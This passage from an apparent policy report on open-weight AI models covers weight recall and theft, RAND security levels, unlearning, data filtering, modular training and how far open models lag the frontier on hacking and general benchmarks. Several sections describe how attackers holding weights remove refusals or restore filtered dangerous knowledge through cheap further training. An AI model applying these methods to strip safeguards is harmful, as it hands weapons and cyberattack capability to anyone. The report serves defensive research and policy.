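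Derivatives complicate the count further. Someone who deletes Stable Diffusion 1.5 but keeps one of the hundreds of models made from it still has most of what the original could do. A website that searches for exact duplicates will miss these models, because modifying or quantizing a model changes the file. Casper and colleagues describe statistical methods that can infer from the weights alone which models descend from which. These methods could help a website find derivatives among the models it hosts, but testing a model requires having its file.

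### Availability and possession

Taking down model weights is meant to stop people who don't have a copy from finding one. A recall has to go further and leave nobody with a copy.

A newcomer's experience in July 2025 shows how little Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had limited even the model's availability. The user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted to train the model further but found an error message where its page used to be. Thinking there was a problem with the licence, aki0327 asked for access on Hugging Face's forum. Another user replied that the page no longer existed and gave the address of an identical copy on the same site.

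Anyone can check whether a model is still available by searching for it and trying to download it. It is harder to check whether anyone still has a copy, because a failed search doesn't rule out copies on private drives. That difficulty didn't arise in these cases, because copies remained public after every withdrawal.

Making a model harder to find deters casual users, but it doesn't affect a laboratory or intelligence agency that saved the files on the day of release. The cases are a poor guide to how far a determined effort could reduce availability. Meta sent legal notices and then published newer models. Microsoft deleted its own page, Runway gave a routine reason for removing Stable Diffusion, and Mistral asked for credit. The restored copy of Stable Diffusion was on a large commercial site whose owners could have deleted it in minutes. A government could order every such site to remove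 a model and its derivatives, make possession a crime, and prosecute people who share torrents. No government is known to have tried this with model weights.

No one treated these models as capable of causing mass casualties. If a model could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, many hosts would be frightened into deleting it, and probably many private users too. But some governments and criminals would have a stronger reason to keep it. Such a model would likely be much harder to find than Stable Diffusion but still exist somewhere, though this is a guess that the cases don't establish.

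The known cases may make withdrawal look more hopeless than it is. Journalists write about a deleted model when it turns up again. If a developer removed an obscure model that nobody had saved, the withdrawal may have succeeded without being reported. The models in the known cases were also small by later standards. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, is about 32 times the size of the largest file in the Mistral leak, so fewer hobbyists will keep a spare copy.

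### Stolen weights

A developer may never notice a theft, so the safest course is to prevent it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) set out what this would take, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

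| Security level | Attacks it should usually stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professionals, and skilled groups that give the target low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by organised criminals or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
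| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few governments with the strongest cyber forces |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL3 a developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and requires the rest to use software that resists copying. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was neither feasible nor necessary.

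At SL4 the hardware itself limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. This exploits the one respect in which weights are awkward to steal, their size. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying Kimi K3 would take:

1.56 trillion bytes ÷ 1 million bytes per second = 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

That would give the developer more than two weeks to notice. An attacker who could first quantize the model to 594 gigabytes, the size of the smallest version that Unsloth offers, would need about a week. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously hamper legitimate work.

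SL5 requires developers to keep weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and the Mistral model. LLaMA reached the public after Meta had given the files to outside researchers, and the Mistral model leaked through a customer's employee. Perfect security in the developers' own buildings would not have prevented either leak, because other people already had the weights. Every organisation that receives a copy needs to protect it as well as the developer does.

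Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft up to December 2025, and RAND's interviews make that even less reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. RAND also notes that most such intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

If a developer discovered a theft quickly, police could seize a criminal's drives, but they couldn't be sure the thief had no backup. They couldn't seize a foreign government's drives. RAND points out that once a developer publishes the weights, guarding particular copies has no further value. Any protection meant to last after publication has to be built into the weights themselves.

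## Experiments on keeping a dangerous capability out of published weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, but if a developer could make a model that lacks a particular dangerous capability, nobody would need to recall it to contain that danger. Researchers have tried several ways of making such a model. They usually test these methods by acting as an attacker who has the weights and can change them.

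### Refusing and not knowing

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training mainly changes whether a model answers, so the model may still have learned the dangerous material, and people who have the weights can remove the refusals. If the model never learned the material, an attacker who removes the refusals still has to teach it the subject.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows that refusals can give a misleading picture of what a model can do. As released, it refused to answer a set of questions about the stages of making a biological threat, so it scored zero. Human experts score about 20%. OpenAI's researchers then made a test copy that no longer refused and had extra training in biology. This copy outscored the experts, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

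Some developers also try to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but the results have been poor. Casper and colleagues measure durability by how many steps of further training a method withstands, and in tests by outsiders, the best methods lasted only several hundred. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that anyone can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

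In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build safeguards that would survive tampering with a model's weights. Their method simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks achieve less. They used it to restrict knowledge about weapons and to make refusals harder to remove, and claimed that it was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried.

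Five researchers thanked in their acknowledgements helped write a less favourable assessment later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Qi and colleagues. As O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Deep Ignorance*, the method struggled against further training, and the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. A real attacker can use attacks that a defence's developers did not train against.

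### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep their models from ever learning material related to biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got the full collection, while others got a version from which a filter had removed documents on these subjects.

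The filter first searched each document for a list of terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small AI classifier could then read the remaining documents and decide which to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed all the remaining documents, including many harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

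The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. On the standard test, always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge showed no measurable loss.

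The team then attacked its own models by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after the original training. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which a company might do innocently, didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened the added defences in the other models.

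O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the subject harder to relearn, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien's team suspects the difference arises because specialised facts come from a small share of documents, while abusive language or a willingness to obey needs no precise knowledge.

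### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had a skilled team and at least $1 million worth of computing power, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

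For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and laboratory procedures. The trained model did slightly better than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of the company's tests and worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 percentage points above DeepSeek's R1, which was already public.

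To make the model better at cyberattacks, the researchers trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. It failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" capability as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach that level in either subject, and their conclusion helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights.

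OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but it also attacked that model with far more money and skill than academic teams have. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The method deserves copying, but OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was too weak to be highly dangerous, which doesn't show that it had removed a dangerous capability. The same test could find a stronger model highly dangerous.

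OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving the amount of data it used from several biology collections. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They didn't try adding back the documents OpenAI had filtered out, so an attacker might be able to make the model more dangerous than they did.

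They also warned against judging a model only by how much it adds to what is already public, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

### Removable modules and other results from 2026

Filtering requires a developer to choose one version of the model. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that the public version lacks, but training a second large model for it is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this problem. Most of the researchers work at the software company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

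One method adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. During training, a text on virology always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the rest of the network, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in those modules. The developer can keep them in a version for approved users and delete them from the weights it publishes. It has to delete them rather than switch them off, because anyone with the file could switch them on again.

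The researchers compared models by a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict a text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model does, and a ratio of 0.6 means that it does only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Much of the knowledge that remains at 0.6 is of general grammar and vocabulary, which help to predict any text.

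In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Deleting the modules worked about as well as filtering and took one training run instead of five. The simulated attacker then trained each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. This training mostly reversed a rival unlearning method but had much less effect on the modular and filtered models.

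The modular method clearly outperformed ordinary filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, it left a compute ratio of 0.60 on the unwanted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This matters because no filter catches every dangerous document on the internet. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

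In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic called this work potentially promising. But developers would also have to guard the withheld modules. Each set of modules in the main experiment had 49 million weights, a small fraction of the whole model, so a thief could copy it much faster than the full weights. Anyone who combined stolen modules with the published model would restore the missing capability.

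In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford looked for a stronger form of filtering by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens of further training to undo token filtering as to undo a leading unlearning method. Removing whole documents was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found with different models and a different subject.

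*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medicine as its test topic, combined filtering with training that pushes the model away from the unwanted text. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone. This is a large improvement over filtering, which had looked like the best method a year earlier, but outside testers may find weaknesses, as they did with Tamirisa and colleagues' method.

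### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

A developer can remove many specialised papers on viruses from a model's training data without making the model noticeably worse at law, translation or programming. This can also remove knowledge useful for making vaccines, because some of the same knowledge is needed to make biological weapons. But a company whose customers mostly write software and emails can accept a model that knows less virology.

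Hacking requires some of the same skills those customers pay for. A programmer fixing a flaw must first find it and understand how it could cause harm, and an attacker starts with the same work. The US government suspended Fable 5 after researchers got it to identify flaws in software, an ability that any good programming assistant needs. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem for filtering.

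OpenAI's test also suggests that a model could become a better hacker without learning anything new about hacking, and a filter on security texts would not prevent this. When gpt-oss failed at hacking challenges, it was usually because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. These faults have little to do with security, and developers are working hard to correct them because they make a model worse at every long task.

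Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity, but the cybersecurity material in their experiment consisted of academic papers, and the model still learned from a large collection of ordinary computer code. A model that is worse at predicting security papers may be just as good at finding a mistake in a program, and the experiment did not test that. The researchers warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

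### How the missing knowledge can return

Someone who has the weights can train the model on the missing subject, as the simulated attackers did. Filtering slows this down because the model has to learn the material for the first time. But the attacker doesn't start from nothing, since the filtered models had already learned to read scientific prose and had learned plenty of related material.

The same problem affects models trained on biological sequences rather than text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which further training on the excluded genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had hoped to limit.

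A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a document, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when each question came with the relevant summary. An added defence that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text helped at first, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

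In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought an attacker would gain little from giving a model documents, because someone who could find the right paper could also read it. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead authors, has since changed his mind. In an online post from autumn 2026, he points out that he can program but still gets enormous help from AI systems that run his experiments around the clock (O'Brien, 2026). By the same reasoning, a person with the right papers might benefit greatly from a model that can plan from them, find mistakes and keep working. O'Brien now worries that his earlier work painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and he considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models.

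His change of mind is persuasive because the experiment he is reassessing already contained the evidence for it. The better a model is at general reasoning, the more it can do with a document it has never seen. It might even work out some of the missing material from harmless science, a possibility Casper and colleagues leave open. Developers can't remove general reasoning without losing most of the reason to publish the model.

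### A cost that falls with time

Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard. Tamper resistance can therefore only make removing a safeguard more expensive, and that expense falls as chips and training methods improve. The developer can't strengthen the safeguards in weights that have already been published.

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the computing cost was already low. The attack used two chips for 17 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each chip:

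2 chips × 17 hours × $3 = $102

The attack didn't fully restore the missing knowledge, but an attacker who could afford this much could probably afford several times more. Even a far stronger defence would weaken with time. If restoring a capability cost $100,000 today and the cost halved every year, it would be about $3,000 in five years.

A higher cost still excludes many people, and computing power is only part of that cost. An attacker also needs good training data. The test questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and they were deliberately harmless. Someone assembling dangerous material would need expert knowledge and might attract attention. A lone attacker may give up, even if a government would not. The UK AI Security Institute counts careful selection of training data among the most important techniques for managing the risks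 of open-weight models. It cites filtering's greater resistance to further training, but acknowledges that no current method guarantees safety.

This reply has a serious weakness, because only one person has to pay to restore the capability. That person can publish the altered weights, and everyone else can download them for almost nothing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Training data can spread the same way, and AI can help produce it, as when OpenAI used o3 to create some of the biology exercises for its own test.

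Making a capability hard to restore therefore protects best when the people able to restore it have reasons to keep the result to themselves. A government weapons programme probably would have such reasons, and a criminal group might. Hobbyists who restore a model as a technical challenge often want others to use it. They would probably be more reluctant to share a model that helps make viruses than one that swears, but a single upload could make the capability available to everyone.

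### How far the experiments are from current models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than any of the models in these experiments.

| Experiment | Weights in the model | Kimi K3 is larger by (arithmetic) | Simulated attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | About 120 billion | 23 times | At least $1 million of computing power |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 400 times | 305 million tokens |
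| Roland and colleagues | Up to 5 billion | 560 times | About 0.5 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion | 1,600 times | Enough tokens to match an unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 2,800 times | Enough tokens to match an unfiltered model |

Results from small models don't clearly show what would happen at K3's size. Roland and colleagues found that both filtering and their modular method became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But they gave the attacker the same half a million tokens every time, while the amount of text used to train the model increased. Rathi and Radford let the attacker keep training until the model caught up, and found that larger models needed less further training relative to their original training. Both results can be true, because the total training an attack needs may rise with model size while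 becoming a smaller share of the developer's original training.

Of the models in the table, gpt-oss is the closest in size to K3, and halving some of its biology data had no clear effect. That is weak evidence against filtering, because the model could still learn from the other half. But it means the encouraging results all come from models at least 400 times smaller than K3.

The tests also measure the danger indirectly, because answering multiple-choice questions or predicting medical papers is much easier than guiding someone through weeks of laboratory work. A model that fails these tests probably lacks some necessary knowledge, but it might still help a person who has the right documents. A model that relearns enough to pass them isn't necessarily useful to an attacker.

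Even OpenAI's test had a limited budget by government standards. Its researchers acknowledged that they had little training data and used fairly simple tools. Better tools released later can make the same weights more capable. Their conclusion that gpt-oss added little danger also rested on a comparison with the other models available in August 2025.

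## Measurements of how long a published model stays near the frontier

That comparison was soon out of date. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss-120b, scores 150.0, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.2. In less than nine months, the gap between gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's main hosted model grew from about 9 points to about 17. The gpt-oss weights had not changed, and anyone who had them could do at least as much with them as before.

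### Rank, absolute capability and cost

People who say that published models decay may mean their rank, their absolute capability or their cost, and these change in different ways.

A model's rank is its position relative to the frontier. Researchers usually express it as a lag in months, and it worsens whenever somebody releases a better model. Absolute capability is the range of tasks the model can complete, regardless of what other models can do. It doesn't fall over time because the weights stay the same, and it can rise if people find better ways to use the model. Cost is what someone pays for the model to do a given task, which depends on chips, electricity, software and the number of tokens the model processes.

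An illustrative example shows how far rank and absolute capability can diverge. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is 4 months behind the frontier. A year later the same weights are 16 months behind. Suppose also that the longest task frontier models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it, doubles every 4 months. Then:

task length relative to the frontier = 1 ÷ 2<sup>(months behind ÷ months per doubling)</sup>

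on release day: 1 ÷ 2<sup>(4 ÷ 4)</sup> = 1/2

a year later: 1 ÷ 2<sup>(16 ÷ 4)</sup> = 1/16

If the published model could handle ten-hour tasks on release day, the frontier could handle twenty-hour ones. A year later, the frontier would handle 160-hour tasks, while the published model would still handle ten-hour ones, a sixteenth as long. This fraction depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If task length doubled every 8 months, the published model would handle tasks a quarter as long as the frontier's.

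### The lag on hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured in detail how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in one dangerous ability, hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

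AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

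The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model had to attack from start to finish without help. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alert carries no penalty, so the range is easier to attack than a well-run company's network.

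| Open-weight model | Comparable hosted models on the short tasks | Comparable hosted model on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months. It had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, because V4-Pro did worse on the cyber range than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier for hacking.

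AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence. The ranges also don't show why a model stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may not have known how to carry out the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. Open-weight models might do slightly better with more careful prompting and tools, which AISI didn't try. AISI also warned that its results cover only hacking and shouldn't be used to infer how far open-weight models lag in biology or any other field.

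In April 2026, two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 matched hosted models older than these two. A 4-month lag means that hosted models were as capable 4 months ago as open-weight models are now, but it can't be used to predict when open-weight models will reach the present frontier.

Kimi K3 gave an early indication. Four days before Moonshot published its weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported a joint test. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one part, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. The flaws came from the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models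 by a wide margin* gives the results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public versions of those models would have refused some of this work, while K3 helped with all of it.

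K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. On ExploitBench, K3 was still much closer to GLM-5.2 than to the leading models, but it completed the entire attack in "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. A model can therefore rank well below the frontier and still do real damage.

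The narrowing that AISI found may not have lasted. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the hosted frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Barry used Epoch AI's own index of hacking tests, so the two figures don't prove that the lag grew.

### The lag on general ability

Epoch AI has also estimated the lag on its general index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged 4 months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

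The 4-month average lag depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Because index scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required its best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would have been 6 months. That 2-month difference is larger than the change since Epoch AI's previous estimate, which was an average of 3 months for January 2023 to October 2025.

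Raschka (2026), who writes about how language models work, made a later measurement that includes K3 and its successor. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses an index from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each open-weight release, he found the first day on which a publicly available hosted model had reached the same score.

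| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind on release | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | 934 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | 812 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | 224 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 | 177 |

Raschka gives the release-day figures and the last two entries in the right-hand column. Each of the other entries in that column is the release-day figure plus the number of days since release. K3 was about three months behind when Moonshot published it and more than seven months behind in early December.

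The release-day figures show no steady narrowing, since Meta's Llama was closer to the frontier in 2024 than K3 was in 2026. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, which projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under 5 months. When Raschka published on 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

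Any single figure for the lag also averages over abilities for which the lag differs greatly. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 took first place in a contest where people judge the visible parts of websites that models build. K3 scored about 39% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some hosted models scored close to 90%. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Someone worried about a particular danger needs to know the lag for the abilities behind it, and public measurements of this exist mainly for hacking.

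### Why the measured lag may be too short

Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Developers can train on public test questions or close imitations of them, and the model will then score better than it performs on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than hosted ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers try harder to raise public scores. When Kimi K3 came out, the blogger thezvi allowed for this in *On Kimi K3* and guessed that the model was about six months behind the frontier, and at least four. He added that each month of lag now represents more progress than it used to.

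In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it relies on questions or answers that developers can't see. The gap between the best hosted and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. This fits the suspicion about public tests, but the company also replaced several benchmarks, and open-weight models may be worse at the new tasks. An earlier result counts against the suspicion, because K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 when Artificial Analysis tested it in July on office work with entirely private files. The tasks included building spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of documents.

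The measured lag also leaves out models that the public can't use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI similarly notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The published figures are adequate for estimating what the public could do and when. A government comparing open-weight models with the best systems anywhere should expect a longer lag.

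Comparisons across several years are also less reliable, because a test hard enough for the models of 2026 barely separates those of 2023. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all models with one fixed set is a mistake. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) tracks the lag on one such index and warns that the order of the oldest models on it is mostly noise. The evidence that the lag is a few months is much better than the evidence that it has been growing or shrinking since 2023.

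### Gains after release

All these measurements treat a published model as fixed from the day of release, but its owners can improve it, sometimes for very little money.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published in September 2024. That same month OpenAI had released o1-preview, a hosted model that works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Qwen had no such training. The researchers collected 1,000 difficult questions, had one of Google's hosted models write out its reasoning for each, and fine-tuned Qwen on the results. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips. At the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier:

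16 chips × 26/60 hours × $3 ≈ $21

The researchers tested the model on the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition. The original Qwen answered 8 correctly, and the fine-tuned version answered 15. They then had a program insert the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. This raised its score to 17, higher than o1-preview's. So modifications costing about as much as a restaurant meal enabled a four-month-old model to outscore a hosted model of the same age on this test.

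The $21 excludes the researchers' time and the cost of the examples. The test also had only thirty questions, and the improved model remained well behind o1-preview on graduate-level science questions. The 1,000 examples probably taught the model to make better use of what it already knew, rather than much new mathematics. If so, a test on release day would have underestimated what the weights could do. The improvement also depended on a newer hosted model to write the reasoning, and as hosted models advance, they can supply better training examples for old weights.

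People can also improve a model's results without changing its weights, by giving it a web browser, writing better instructions, or running it inside a program that breaks a job into steps and picks the best of several attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such methods together with fine-tuning and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most of the methods improved results as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

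These figures can't be multiplied together, because two methods may correct the same weakness and each figure comes from a benchmark that suits the method. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so a model published in 2026 may have less left to gain than Qwen had. Better tools also help hosted models, so an old open-weight model may become more capable and still fall further behind.

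### The price of a fixed level of performance

In AISI's hacking study, short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the other pair, they cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, making the open-weight model about 45 times cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also made less progress. AISI based these comparisons on the developers' advertised prices, which reflect profit margins and competition as well as the cost of computing.

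Models with open weights can still be expensive to run. On the private test of office work, K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of several benchmarks. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year.

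Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. Cottier and colleagues used the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues used the price of completing a whole benchmark. A model that reasons at length may charge little for each token and use a great many of them. The choice makes an enormous difference to any forecast. For a job that costs $1,000 today, the price in two years would be:

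| Yearly fall | Price after two years (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 5 times | $40 |
| 10 times | $10 |
| 50 times | $0.40 |

The estimates of slower decline are the safer guide to what a user would pay, because users pay for finished work. The steepest declines that Cottier and colleagues found also began only in 2024 and may not continue.

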